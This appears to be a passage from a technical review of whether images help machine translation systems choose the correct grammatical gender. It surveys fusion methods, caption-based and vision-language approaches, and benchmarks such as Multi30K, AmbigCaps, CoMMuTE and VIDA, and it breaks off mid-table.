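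Better image recognition may help. Manabe, Kajiwara and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Adaptation of Image Encoder for Multimodal Manga Translation*, trained an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into numbers, on manga pages. The training tasks included matching hidden panels to the rest of the page and telling whether panels were in the right order. In one example, where the correct translation was "Maybe he was tired", a text-only system and a system with a general-purpose image encoder both wrote "she", while the system with the manga-trained encoder wrote "he". The manga-trained version's BLEU score was only slightly higher than the general-purpose version's, 16.4 against 16.0. The researchers did not count pronoun errors, so we don't know from this one example how often the new encoder corrects the gender.

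Film subtitles are harder to match with pictures because a system has to find the right moment as well as the right person. In *Towards Visually-Guided Movie Subtitle Translation for Indic Languages*, Chintada, Singh and Ekbal (2026) translated subtitles for five films from English into Hindi, Bengali, Telugu, Tamil and Kannada. A small vision-language model described one frame per second. A second model condensed five minutes of descriptions into a summary with entries for the setting, gender, the characters' relationship and the level of politeness. The translation model received this summary with the subtitle.

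They estimate that fewer than 15 per cent of the subtitles depend on the picture. When they added the summaries to every subtitle, the average score on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, rose in Tamil but fell in the other four languages by 1.6 to 5.1 per cent. They blame the drop on frames that did not match the dialogue. Small timing errors affect a five-minute summary less than a description of a single moment, but the summary may cover several men and women, so its gender entry can easily refer to the wrong person.

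Chintada and colleagues also tried using the picture-based translations for only the 30 per cent of subtitles whose text-only translations scored worst. This raised the average score in all five languages. However, finding those subtitles required human translations for comparison, which a working system would not have. Some of the improvement may have come from the selection, because a second attempt at the worst translations will often score higher even without a picture.

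In live interpreting, the people under discussion may be in the room. *Vision-Grounded Machine Interpreting* (Fantinuoli, 2025) describes a prototype that adds a webcam to a speech translation system. If a speaker mentions "the doctor" in English, the camera might show whether the Italian should be *dottore* or *dottoressa*. This works only if the doctor is in view and the system can tell which person is the doctor.

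### Four ways to combine a picture with text

A translation system needs the picture in a form that it can combine with words. The four main methods combine the two at different points, and each can lose information about gender in a different way.

**Gated fusion** adds the picture to the numbers that represent the sentence. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Good for Misconceived Reasons*, first ran each picture through a network trained to classify objects and averaged the result over the whole picture. This gave one list of 2,048 numbers, the image vector, which they shortened to the same length as the list for each word. The model then combines the two:

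Combined representation = text representation + gate × image vector

Gate = sigmoid(A × image vector + B × text representation)

A and B are tables of numbers that the model learns in training. The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so the gate controls how much the picture contributes. Each word has its own gate values, one for each number in its list.

Suppose one number in the representation of "doctor" is negative for a man and positive for a woman. The text gives −0.5 and the picture gives +0.8. With a gate of 0.1, the result is −0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = −0.42, which still indicates a man. Raising the gate to 0.9 gives −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 = +0.22, which indicates a woman. Real models spread this information over many numbers, but the gate scales the picture's contribution in the same way.

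This method can lose gender information at two stages. Averaging discards where each person is, so if a photograph shows a female doctor and a male patient, the system has the same blend of the two for both "doctor" and "patient". The gate can then block what remains, and in Wu and colleagues' trained models its average value fell almost to zero.

**Concatenation** keeps the parts of the picture separate. Li, Ataman and Sennrich (2021), in *Vision Matters When It Should*, used image features from a grid of 14 by 14 cells and placed the resulting 196 lists of numbers after the lists for the words:

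Combined representation = [text representation; image regions]

As the decoder writes each word of the translation, it can give weight to any source word or any cell of the grid, so it could use the cells that show the doctor when it writes *la doctora*. Li and colleagues point out that a grid keeps finer detail than a single averaged vector. But the model has to learn which cells go with which word, and it may give weight to the wrong person. A grid can also cut one person into several pieces.

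Systems can also use regions around detected objects instead of grid cells. *Simultaneous Machine Translation with Visual Context* (Caglayan, Ive and colleagues, 2020) compared the two in systems that start translating before the sentence is complete. The decoder weighs the words and the image regions separately and adds the results. For English sentences beginning "a woman", the systems had to choose between French *un* and *une* after reading only "a". They correctly chose *une* 49 per cent of the time with grid features and 72 per cent with detected objects, while a text-only system never did. When the system wrote the feminine *eine* in a German example, it gave the most weight to a region that the detector had labelled "woman". But this advantage disappears if the detector misses the person or applies the wrong label.

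**A generated caption** turns the picture into words before translation starts. In one version of Fantinuoli's prototype, a model writes a short description of the webcam image, and the translation model receives it along with the transcribed speech. The tags for manga and the summaries for films work in much the same way. The method suits any translation model that accepts extra text, and a person can read the caption to see what information the translation model received.

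The caption is also the only visual information that reaches the translation model. If it reads "a doctor talking to a patient", the doctor's gender remains as unclear as in the original sentence, even if the photograph shows it. A caption that wrongly mentions a man is worse, because it gives the model a false cue. Fantinuoli tested captions on 40 sentences containing an ambiguous word, such as Italian *chiave*, which can mean "key" or "wrench". The system chose the right meaning in 21 cases from speech alone, in 34 with a caption, and in 21 with a caption from an unrelated scene. Captions can work well when they mention the relevant detail, but a caption writer who doesn't know what will be ambiguous may leave it out.

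**A vision-language model** can take the picture and the sentence together and write the translation itself. It typically has an image encoder, a language model and an adapter that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can process alongside words. *Context-Informed Machine Translation of Manga using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) applies this approach to comics. Manabe and colleagues point out that its general-purpose image encoder may not interpret drawings accurately.

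This method doesn't need a caption that mentions the doctor's gender, and the sentence can affect which parts of the picture the model uses. The image encoder or the adapter may still drop small details, such as a face in the background. The language model can also default to the masculine because of bias learned in training, even when the picture contains enough information to choose the feminine. Unlike captioning, this method produces no intermediate text that would show which of these errors occurred.

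### When is a picture strong enough to change the translation?

Even a system that uses the picture correctly may keep the wrong gender if its preference from the text is strong. Take "The doctor is tired" again, with a photograph of the doctor. Suppose the text alone gives the masculine a probability of 95 per cent and the feminine 5 per cent, which makes the odds 19 to 1. Suppose also that a photograph like this one is nine times as likely if the doctor is a woman as if the doctor is a man. Bayes' rule combines the two by multiplication:

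Odds with the picture = odds from the text × strength of the picture

19/1 × 1/9 = 19/9

The masculine is still more likely, by 19 to 9. If the text odds are 7 to 3 for the masculine, the same photograph changes them to 7 to 27, making the feminine more likely.

| Text, masculine to feminine | Picture, masculine to feminine | Combined | Probability of the masculine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 to 1 | 1 to 9 | 19 to 9 | 68% |
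| 7 to 3 | 1 to 9 | 7 to 27 | 21% |
| 19 to 1 | 1 to 99 | 19 to 99 | 16% |

With a picture of strength 9 to 1, the feminine is the more probable choice only if the text gives the masculine a probability below 90 per cent. Visual evidence of this strength can therefore correct a mild bias but not a strong one. A clearer picture, as in the last row, can overcome odds of 19 to 1.

In the first row, the picture raises the probability of the feminine form from 5 to 32 per cent. A system that always picks the more likely form will still write *el doctor*, as it would without the picture. An unchanged translation therefore does not prove that the picture had no effect inside the model.

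These numbers are invented for illustration. Multiplying them assumes that the text and the picture are independent evidence once the doctor's gender is fixed. That assumption fails if both reflect the same stereotype. For example, an image model might favour "man" because of a white coat, while the language model does the same because of the word "doctor". Multiplying the two would then count the association between medicine and men twice.

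Translation models don't do this calculation as a separate step. They learn in training how much the picture should affect each word, and they can learn to give it too little influence. In gated fusion, a gate close to zero has the same effect as a picture with odds of 1 to 1, so the combined odds stay at 19 to 1 however clearly the photograph shows a woman.

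## Do translation models trained with pictures use them for gender?

Early translation models trained with pictures made almost no use of them, including for gender. Most learned from Multi30K, a collection of about 30,000 photographs with English descriptions and human translations into German, French and Czech. The English text is usually enough for a correct translation, so the models learned to rely little on the photographs. When researchers removed gender from the text, similar models did take it from the pictures, but they still chose the wrong pronoun about one time in five.

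### The incongruent-image test

A model that relies on photographs should translate worse when it receives the wrong one. Elliott (2018), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Translation*, turned this idea into a test. The system translates each sentence twice, once with its own photograph and once with a random one from the same dataset. The sentence stays the same, so any difference in quality comes from the picture:

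Image awareness = average of (score with the right image − score with an unrelated image)

Elliott tested three English–German systems on 1,014 Multi30K sentences and repeated the shuffling five times.

| System | How the picture enters | Meteor, right image | Meteor, unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| trgmul | Multiplied into the numbers for each German word | 57.3 | 57.3 |
| decinit | Sets the decoder's starting state | 57.0 | 56.8 |
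| hierattn | Decoder weighs separate areas of the picture | 55.0 | 53.3 |

The drop for decinit was statistically significant, but a reader would hardly notice it. Elliott also compared the probability that each system gave to the human translation. By that measure, the right pictures helped trgmul but not decinit, so only hierattn passed both versions of the test. It was the only one of the three that kept information about where things were in the picture. However, it had the lowest score even with the right photographs. With an unrelated photograph, its translation replaced the Mardi Gras beads round a man's neck with a Hawaiian shirt.

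Wu and colleagues tracked how much their gated fusion model used the picture during training. The gate's average value started above 0.5, fell to about 0.48 after one pass through the training data, and by the end was below one hundred-trillionth on every test set. The model still tended to score slightly higher than a text-only one.

To find out why, Wu and colleagues trained three multimodal designs with random numbers in place of the image features. Across three test sets and two target languages, the versions with pictures scored higher than the text-only model in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the versions with random numbers did so in 13. The researchers attribute the gains to regularization, in which noise during training keeps a model from fitting its examples too closely. A higher score therefore doesn't prove that a model uses the pictures.

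### Why the models ignored the photographs

Multi30K's German translators worked from the English text without seeing the photographs, so they had to guess where the English was ambiguous, as a text-only system does. English "wall" is *Wand* inside a building and *Mauer* outside, and Li and colleagues found that the German translations don't always match the photograph. The translators also had to guess gender, and in the baseball example from Frank and colleagues, the first translator used masculine nouns for players who turned out to be women. If a training example contains such a mistake, a model that takes the players' gender from the photograph moves further from the translation it is trained to match.

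But this can't be the whole explanation. Elliott notes that Multi30K's French translators did see the photographs, and the gate in Wu and colleagues' model also fell almost to zero for French.

The other likely reason is that the photographs add little to the text. Futeral, Schmid and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling Ambiguity with Images*, searched three English–French test sets for sentences with a noun or verb whose meaning only the photograph could settle. They found 21 in 1,000, 20 in 1,000 and 6 in 461. Their count leaves out gender, but Frank and colleagues' corrections suggest that gender would add only a few more. *Adding Multimodal Capabilities to a Text-only Translation Model* (2024) reports that its model reached state-of-the-art Multi30K scores from the text alone.

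Models can learn to use the photographs if researchers hide part of the text. In *Probing the Need for Visual Context in Multimodal Machine Translation* (2019), Caglayan, Madhyastha and colleagues blamed the earlier failures on Multi30K's short, simple and repetitive sentences. They found that models translated better with pictures when some of the source text was missing. Wu and colleagues hid the words for visible things, about 45 per cent of the text. Gated fusion then scored 14.8 BLEU, while the text-only model and the version with random numbers both scored 11.4.

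Even then, the model could take the wrong information from a picture. In one case it incorrectly wrote *Frauen* ("women"), apparently because a woman was in the top right corner of the photograph. Averaging over a whole picture would be expected to cause this problem.

Models trained on Multi30K also ignored pictures when the test sentences were more ambiguous. Li and colleagues tested such models on Multisense, a set of sentences with verbs that have several possible translations, and using unrelated images still made no substantial difference. Some of the verb meanings were rare or absent in Multi30K, so the models may not have learned the right translations.

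### A correct feminine form that became masculine

The system that ranked first for both German and French in a 2018 competition for translation with pictures also gained almost nothing from the pictures. *The MeMAD Submission to the WMT18 Multimodal Translation Task* (Grönroos, Huet and colleagues, 2018) describes a test in which the researchers replaced each photograph's features with the average for the whole training set. BLEU scores changed by less than 0.1 in both languages. Most changes in the translations were small differences in word order, and the researchers found no clear case in which a picture had resolved an ambiguity.

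In one reported case, the picture caused an error. An English description referred to a dog's owner as "her", and the system correctly wrote the feminine *eine Besitzerin* without the photograph but the masculine *ein Besitzer* when given it. The photograph shows a person with short hair and trousers.

The system had no direct information about the owner's hair or clothes from which to judge her gender. Its image features were 80 numbers, each recording how much of the picture one type of object covered. These types include a single category for people, "person", and none for hair or trousers. Other objects in the picture may have caused the change, or it may have been close to random. The example does show that image features can override a gender cue in the text and make the translation worse than it would have been without a picture.

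Grönroos and colleagues suspect that their training data is partly why the system made little use of images. They had added captions for about 100,000 more photographs, which they translated with a text-only system. When a caption didn't state a person's gender, that system would often have chosen a masculine German noun, so the multimodal system would have learned from many examples in which the noun was masculine whatever the photograph showed.

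### AmbigCaps: removing gender from the text

Li and colleagues dealt with both weaknesses of Multi30K by working backwards from English captions. They started with Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3.3 million images with captions that already used general words such as "person" and "actor" instead of names. They removed captions containing words such as "woman", "gentleman" or "king". They also removed occupations that appeared with only one gender, such as "football player", which always came with a masculine pronoun.

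Google Translate then turned the remaining captions into Turkish, which removed the gender from the pronouns. The models had to translate the Turkish back into English, with the original captions as the correct answers. In one example, the original caption contains "his", but the Turkish doesn't show the person's gender, so the picture is the only direct evidence for choosing "his" over "her".

The resulting dataset, AmbigCaps, has 91,601 sentences. Li and colleagues used 1,000 for testing, 1,000 for validation, and the rest for training. The English side contains 109,440 gendered pronouns, or about 1.2 per sentence, compared with 0.13 in Multi30K. The researchers also made a Turkish version of Multi30K in the same way, so that they could compare the two datasets.

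They measured gender accuracy by looking for pronouns. A sentence counts as male if it contains "he", "him", "his" or "himself", and as female if it contains "she", "her", "hers" or "herself". Sentences with both kinds or neither don't count. A translation is correct if it falls into the same category as the original caption.

The models used either gated fusion or concatenation. Some also used word dropout, which randomly replaces words in the Turkish sentence with a placeholder during training. The table shows gender accuracy averaged over five training runs. The scores for unrelated images were calculated from the published drops in accuracy.

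| Model | Turkish Multi30K, right image | Turkish Multi30K, unrelated image | AmbigCaps, right image | AmbigCaps, unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 67.0% | – | 73.9% | – |
| Gated fusion | 72.2% | 71.7% | 80.9% | 64.4% |
| Gated fusion, word dropout | 66.1% | 66.6% | 79.3% | 63.2% |
| Concatenation | 72.2% | 73.6% | 79.4% | 61.3% |
| Concatenation, word dropout | 68.7% | 65.2% | 79.0% | 60.8% |

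On AmbigCaps, the right picture raised gender accuracy by 7 percentage points with gated fusion and 5.5 with concatenation. With gated fusion, the share of wrong pronouns fell by about a quarter, from 26.1 to 19.1 per cent. The two designs performed similarly, and Li and colleagues conclude that the dataset matters more than the method of combining text and picture.

### Why a wrong picture did more harm than no picture

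With unrelated images, gated fusion's accuracy on AmbigCaps fell to 64.4 per cent, below the text-only model's 73.9. The drop shows that the model had learned to rely on the pictures, enough that unrelated ones could turn correct guesses from the text into wrong ones.

The odds calculation from the previous section shows how this can happen. Suppose a Turkish caption about a man favours "he" by 7 to 3. A text-only model correctly writes "he". If the model also receives an unrelated photograph of a woman that favours "she" by 9 to 1, the combined odds are 27 to 7 for "she", so it writes the wrong pronoun. A system that relies on pictures therefore needs the right one for each sentence, which is hard to guarantee for film subtitles.

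Results on Turkish Multi30K show why the test with unrelated images is necessary. Adding photographs raised gender accuracy from 67.0 to 72.2 per cent with both gated fusion and concatenation. With unrelated photographs, gated fusion lost only half a point and concatenation gained 1.4, so the improvement can't have come from the content of the pictures. Regularization could explain it, as in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

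Chance could also explain some of it. At Multi30K's average rate, 1,000 test sentences would contain only about 135 gendered pronouns, so a gain of 5 points would amount to about seven sentences. Averaging over five training runs reduces the effect of differences between runs, but every run is tested on the same few sentences.

Word dropout made concatenation more sensitive to pictures but not more accurate. On Turkish Multi30K, unrelated images lowered its BLEU score by 0.90 with dropout and 0.25 without. With dropout, they also lowered its gender accuracy by 3.5 points. However, its gender accuracy with the right images was lower with dropout (68.7 per cent) than without (72.2 per cent). With gated fusion, dropout increased the number of translations that changed with the picture from 20 to 192, but using unrelated images hardly changed the BLEU score. On AmbigCaps, dropout did not improve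 gender accuracy for either design.

### What AmbigCaps leaves open

The results don't show whether the pictures helped women and men equally. Li and colleagues give no separate scores for "he" and "she", or for people in stereotypical and untypical roles. They also don't report how often a model would be right if it always chose the more common pronoun, which makes the text-only score of 73.9 per cent hard to interpret. The gain from pictures could come mainly from correcting a masculine default or from cases where the picture agrees with a stereotype.

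The test with unrelated images can't show whether a model uses the person's appearance, because it changes the person and the background together. A model could improve its score just by associating kitchens with "she" and stadiums with "he". Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out gender bias in the dataset, such as men and women appearing in different kinds of scene.

The filtering probably also made the task easier. By removing occupations that occur with only one gender, Li and colleagues removed some of the strongest associations a model could have learned from the text, so the pictures had weaker associations to override than they would in ordinary text. The researchers consider the dataset unsuitable for real products because of the heavy filtering.

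The Turkish text is also machine-translated. Gender accuracy is measured only on pronouns, so the results may not carry over to target languages with grammatical gender. The measure leaves out captions that contain both "he" and "she", although a model would have to work out which person in the picture is which to translate them correctly.

AmbigCaps also has about three times as many sentences as Multi30K, so the models may have learned to use the pictures because there were more ambiguous captions in total or because such captions made up a larger share of the data. Li and colleagues leave that question open.

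### Later work with AmbigCaps

Making a model rely more on pictures has so far done little to help it translate gender correctly. In *Increasing Visual Awareness in Multimodal Neural Machine Translation*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a gated fusion model on AmbigCaps with two additional goals. One was to make the model's numerical representation of each sentence resemble that of its picture. The other was to give the correct translation a higher probability with the real picture than with a copy missing most of the image information.

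| Training | BLEU | BLEU lost with the wrong or no image | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38.06 | 3.32 | 79.73% |
| With sentence–picture matching | 38.72 | 3.35 | 80.23% |
| With damaged pictures | 38.74 | 4.37 | 79.93% |
| With both | 39.40 | 8.31 | 80.65% |

The full method made the model about two and a half times as sensitive to the picture, but gender accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. That is at most about nine more correct pronouns in 1,000 test sentences, though Ji and colleagues call the increase significant. The BLEU gain of 1.34 suggests that much of the benefit was in words other than pronouns.

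The training goal may also inflate the sensitivity score. A model can widen the gap between real and damaged pictures by translating better with the real ones or worse with the damaged ones. A larger drop in BLEU with a wrong image is therefore weaker evidence of visual grounding if the model was trained to react to bad images.

Two other studies used AmbigCaps to measure general translation quality, not gender accuracy. *LVP-M3* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) extended the dataset to seven languages, with native speakers correcting machine translations. But it translated from English, in which "his" and "her" already show the gender. *Multimodal Machine Translation with Visual Scene Graph Pruning* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) translated between English and Turkish in both directions, using a method that discards objects in the picture that seem irrelevant to the sentence.

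| Study | Direction | Text only, BLEU | With pictures, BLEU | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | English to German | 49.0 | 53.7 | 4.7 |
| Guo and colleagues | English to Turkish | 35.9 | 42.7 | 6.8 |
| Lu and colleagues | English to Turkish | 28.8 | 36.9 | 8.0 |
| Lu and colleagues | Turkish to English | 36.3 | 42.1 | 5.8 |

In both studies, the largest gain was for translation into Turkish, where the system doesn't need to choose between "he" and "she", so gender can't explain these gains. The pictures may have helped with other words, but the multimodal models also had extra components, which may account for some of the improvement. A higher BLEU score on AmbigCaps is therefore not evidence of better gender translation, even though Li and colleagues built the dataset to test gender.

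Futeral and colleagues object that AmbigCaps covers only gender and requires models to be trained on its own data. Their alternative, CoMMuTE, has 155 English sentences containing an ambiguous word, each with two images and two translations. For example, "We'll have to get rid of that mole" comes with one picture of a skin blemish and one of an animal. For each picture, the model has to give the matching translation a higher probability than the other. A text-only model ranks the two translations the same way for both pictures, so it scores exactly 50 per cent, which solves the baseline problem in AmbigCaps.

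Older multimodal models, trained on Multi30K, scored between 49 and 51 per cent on CoMMuTE. Lu and colleagues' 2025 model, also trained on Multi30K for this test, scored only 51.0 per cent in German and 50.6 in French. Futeral and colleagues' own model scored 67.1 per cent in French, 59.0 in German and 55.6 in Czech. It was trained both to translate and to fill in missing words in English captions with the help of the image. Without the caption training, it scored 52.0 per cent in French. On Multi30K, the standard benchmark, its translations were no better than those of a comparable text-only model, so that benchmark did not reveal its ability to use images.

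More recent work still focuses on ambiguity in general. *VIDA* (2026), a dataset for translating English captions into Chinese, includes a prompt for the model to state which ambiguity the picture resolved, or to say that the caption was clear without it. CoMMuTE's paired design would also reveal a masculine default if "The doctor is tired" appeared once with a photograph of a man and once with one of a woman.

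## Do captions and vision-language models settle the gender?

Captions and vision-language models sometimes supply the right gender, but there is little evidence that they do so reliably. Translation systems often follow a plain statement of a person's gender, so a caption that states it should help. But in a test with 40 sentences, a caption led to only five more correct translations than speech alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Larger tests from 2026 show that recent models use pictures to translate ambiguous words, but they don't score gender separately.

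### Stating the gender in words

Hebrew verbs agree in gender with their subject, so "I love you" has one translation for a male speaker and another for a female one. In *Filling Gender & Number Gaps in Neural Machine Translation with Black-box Context Injection*, Moryossef, Aharoni and Goldberg (2019) gave Google Translate the missing information by adding a few words to each sentence, turning "I love you" into "She said to them: I love you". After translation, a script deleted the Hebrew for "She said to them:". The colon kept the added words grammatically separate in 99.8 per cent of the translations, so the script could remove them without damaging the rest.

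The test text was 1,244 sentences from a stand-up show by Sarah Silverman, with the Hebrew subtitles as the reference translation. A woman addresses an audience throughout, so "She said to them:" is the correct addition.

| Added words | BLEU | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.67 | – |
| "He said:" | 19.20 | 0.53 |
| "He said to them:" | 19.50 | 0.83 |
| "I said:" | 19.84 | 1.17 |
| "I said to them:" | 20.23 | 1.56 |
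| "She said:" | 20.80 | 2.13 |
| "She said to them:" | 20.97 | 2.30 |

Even adding the wrong gender raised the score, so gender can't account for the whole gain. Moryossef and colleagues suspect that the word "said" prompts more conversational Hebrew, which suits a comedy show. Adding "I said:" raised the score by 1.17 points, although the phrase contains no information about gender and barely changed the share of feminine verbs. Adding "She said:" raised the score by 0.96 points more than that, so by this comparison, less than half of its total gain came from gender.

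The verbs are better evidence. Without any added words, Google Translate used far fewer feminine verbs after "I" than the subtitles did. Adding "She said:" brought the share of feminine verbs much closer to the subtitles' share, though it was still too low.

The method also failed in four of the ten languages the researchers tried, with one sentence in each. In Portuguese, Russian and Catalan, the translation stayed masculine after "She said:", and in Czech it was feminine even after "He said:". Both versions were correct in the other six languages. One sentence is weak evidence about any single language, but the failures show that a system can ignore an explicit statement of gender.

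A caption is a weaker hint than "She said:". Moryossef and colleagues knew the speaker's gender and supplied it themselves, whereas a captioning model may leave it out or get it wrong. The grammar of "She said: I am tired" also makes it clear that "she" is the speaker, but if the caption is "A woman is standing at a desk", the translation model has to infer that the woman is the speaker.

A caption can correct the translation only if it gives the right gender and the translation model applies that gender to the right word. Suppose captions give the correct gender for 75 per cent of the women in a set of pictures, and the model applies it to the right word in 80 per cent of those cases. The captions then produce the correct feminine form for 60 per cent of the women (0.75 × 0.80). The other 40 per cent get whatever form the system would have chosen anyway, which is often the masculine.

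### A test with 40 sentences

Fantinuoli tested the whole webcam interpreting prototype, using GPT-4o both to write the captions and to translate. The gender test has 40 short, speech-like sentences with no gender cue in their wording, each paired with an image of a person whose gender is identifiable. Two other sets of 40 cover words with several meanings and sentences with an ambiguous structure, such as "Paul bought green shirts and shoes", where the shoes may or may not be green.

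| Input | Gender | 95% confidence interval | Ambiguous words | Ambiguous structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech only | 57.5% | 42–72% | 52.5% | 50.0% |
| Speech and caption | 70.0% | 55–82% | 85.0% | 50.0% |
| Speech and image | 67.5% | 52–80% | 72.5% | 55.0% |
| Speech and unrelated caption | 50.0% | 35–65% | 52.5% | 55.0% |

The paper's paragraph on gender mislabels the scores, giving two for the image and none for speech alone. The same figures also appear, by mistake, in the paragraph on sentence structure. The table follows that second copy, which agrees with the paper's discussion.

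Each sentence has two possible readings, so guessing would be right half the time. The gender scores with a caption and with the image are both significantly above 50 per cent, but neither is significantly better than the 57.5 per cent scored with speech alone, which is the more relevant comparison.

Fantinuoli compared two conditions using McNemar's test, which considers only the sentences whose result changed. The caption raised the number of correct translations from 23 to 28. If the caption were equally likely to correct or spoil a translation, a difference at least this large would occur 24 per cent of the time, according to the published result. For ambiguous words, the caption added 13 correct translations, and the corresponding probability is below 0.2 per cent.

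The gender result is therefore compatible with either no benefit or a useful one. If captions really add 12.5 percentage points and change results about as often as in the example, a test would need roughly 135 sentences to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain.

The 50 per cent baseline can also hide a masculine default. Suppose the pictures show 20 men and 20 women, and the system translates every man correctly. If adding the caption raises the total from 23 correct translations to 28, the number of women translated correctly rises from 3 to 8, and the other 12 still get a masculine form. Fantinuoli doesn't give separate scores for men and women, so the actual split could be quite different.

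Captions probably helped more with ambiguous words than with gender because they tend to name objects and places. A description of a workshop makes "wrench" a more likely translation of the Italian *chiave* than "key", even if it doesn't mention a wrench. But several captions left out a person's gender even though the image showed it. Fantinuoli suggests explicitly asking the captioning model for such details.

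Missing details in captions can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4o still got 13 of the 40 sentences wrong when it received the image directly instead of a caption. Either it didn't extract the person's gender from the image or it didn't apply it to the right word, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

Fantinuoli also concludes that misleading visual information does no harm compared with speech alone. For gender, 20 of 40 sentences were translated correctly with unrelated captions and 23 with speech alone, but 40 sentences are too few to rule out a real loss. The models trained on AmbigCaps, which relied more heavily on pictures, did clearly worse with unrelated images than a text-only model.

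*CaMMT* (2025), a much larger test, also reports more accurate gender when models are given images. It contains more than 5,800 images, each with matching captions in English and a regional language, and compares translations by five vision-language models with and without the image. Translations made with the image generally did better in both automatic scoring and human evaluation, especially on culturally specific items, ambiguous wording and correct gender. The abstract doesn't quantify the improvement in gender, so it supports Fantinuoli's finding that images help, but not the size of the effect.

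### When a model reacts to the picture but keeps its first choice

CoMMuTE, the paired test from the previous section, helps to explain how a model can register a picture and still produce the wrong translation. Futeral and colleagues built it entirely around words with more than one meaning, so it doesn't test gender, although the paper on *VIDA* describes it as covering gender too.

The standard CoMMuTE score compares two translations with the same picture. Kashani Motlagh, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Role of Imagery in Multimodal Machine Translation*, added a second score that checks whether the model assigns the same translation a higher probability with the right picture than with the wrong one.

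The earlier example of "The doctor is tired" shows how the two scores can differ. The text alone favours the masculine by 19 to 1, and each picture favours the gender it shows by 9 to 1.

| Picture | Masculine translation | Feminine translation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 5% |
| A woman | 68% | 32% |
| A man | 99.4% | 0.6% |

Each translation is more likely with its own picture than with the other, so the new score is 100 per cent. But the masculine translation is more likely than the feminine with either picture, so the standard score is 50 per cent, the same as for a system that receives no picture.

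Kashani Motlagh and colleagues found this kind of gap in a simplified version of Futeral and colleagues' English–French model. It responded correctly to the picture in 81 per cent of cases but ranked the correct translation higher in only 63 per cent. When both sentences in a pair had to be right, the figures were 66 and 26 per cent. Two other models hardly responded to the pictures, scoring 58 and 51 per cent on the new measure.

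The researchers then blended the two pictures for each sentence into one, so that the image no longer showed which meaning was right. Replacing the blend with the correct picture changed 13 per cent of the model's choices from wrong to right and none from right to wrong. In another 37 per cent of cases, the model preferred the wrong translation with both the blend and the correct picture.

Clearer pictures did little to change this. The researchers collected four more images for each meaning and selected the pairs that the model distinguished best. The share of correct reactions rose to 96 per cent, but that of correct choices only to 67 per cent. Adjusting how they calculated the probabilities didn't close the gap either. They concluded that the model's text-based preference was too strong for the picture to overcome.

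The same problem is likely to affect gender, since many translation models default strongly to the masculine. If the model already recognises the woman in the picture, a better image encoder would help little, and developers would have to weaken the default or give the picture more influence. However, the model in this experiment dates from 2022 and has about one billion parameters, so the size of the gap may be very different in current systems.

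### Recent models and pictures

The 2026 models in VIDA clearly use the picture. VIDA's 2,500 English captions contain words or phrases that a translator into Chinese can interpret correctly only with the image. VIDA sorts these ambiguities by whether they come from word meaning, sentence structure, context or cultural knowledge, and has no category for gender. A translation counts as correct only if it resolves every ambiguity marked in the caption.

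| Model | Right image | No image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters | 46.5% | 38.1% | 36.1% |
| Gemma 4, 26 billion | 44.5% | 36.2% | 34.4% |

The right image raised accuracy by about eight percentage points in both models, while unrelated images lowered it by only about two points compared with no image. Even with the right image, more than half of the captions had at least one mistake.

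Both models did worst on collective nouns, where the English uses a general word for a group and the Chinese needs a more specific one. Neither got more than about 16 per cent of these captions right. This is perhaps the closest VIDA comes to the problem of translating gender, because the translator has to add a detail that the picture shows and the source text leaves out.

Extra training can improve this ability. InternVL3, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, translated 12.2 per cent of the collective-noun captions correctly before training. Ordinary training on about 1,350 VIDA captions from outside the collective-noun set raised its accuracy to 14.9 per cent. When the training examples also explained how the image resolved each ambiguity, accuracy rose to 32.5 per cent. Models may therefore benefit from working out what is missing before they translate, and a similar method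 might help with gender.

*Beyond Words Alone* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, October 2026) tests stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on translating 498 Chinese social media posts into English. Translating a third of them requires the picture, a third requires knowledge of internet slang, and a third requires both. For example, *danfan* (单反) usually means a type of camera, but next to a photograph of a tennis player it means a one-handed backhand. A specially trained language model scores each translation from 0 to 3.

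All 17 model configurations did better overall with the pictures. The average gain was 0.28 points for posts that need the picture and 0.05 for those that need only knowledge of slang. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of acceptable translations rose from 72.1 to 81.1 per cent. The researchers also tested four of the configurations with unrelated pictures and with descriptions written or checked by people.

| Input (average of four configurations) | Posts that need the picture | All posts |
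|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1.95 | 1.97 |
| Text and unrelated picture | 1.94 | 1.92 |
| Text and right picture | 2.24 | 2.16 |
| Text and human description | 2.32 | 2.20 |

On average, the human descriptions were slightly more useful than the pictures, but the difference varied by model. On posts that need the picture, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 2.45 with the picture and 2.44 with the description. The smaller 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 2.01 with the picture and 2.16 with the description. So Qwen missed some visual details that it could use once they were put into words, while Gemini seems to have extracted most of them itself.

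These gains probably overstate the benefit for ordinary posts, because Li, Qiu and colleagues set out to find posts that depend on the picture. They looked for ones where a Gemini model's translation improved by at least one point with the image. They discarded most of the candidates, including many that models could translate well from the text alone.

In some of the posts, the writer doesn't name the person or thing under discussion because the picture shows it. An English translation of such a post may need "he" or "she", but the researchers don't report how often the models chose the right pronoun. A model could score well by recognising objects and scenes while still defaulting to the masculine for people.

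Results also depend on the kind of text. Senderowicz Guerra and Khrapunova (2026) tested six leading vision-language models on CoMMuTE, CaMMT and a simulated job translating technical documentation. Relevant images helped more in some settings than in others, and the proprietary models were notably sensitive to irrelevant images. A company that adds pictures to its translation process would therefore need to check that each picture is relevant to its text.

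### Do quality metrics register the difference?

Standard quality scores can stay flat or even fall when a model gets better at using pictures. VIDA includes three versions of a larger InternVL3 model with 14 billion parameters.

| Version | BLEU | COMET | Captions with every ambiguity resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 49.9 | 84.9 | 39.7% |
| Ordinary extra training | 51.2 | 85.8 | 42.6% |
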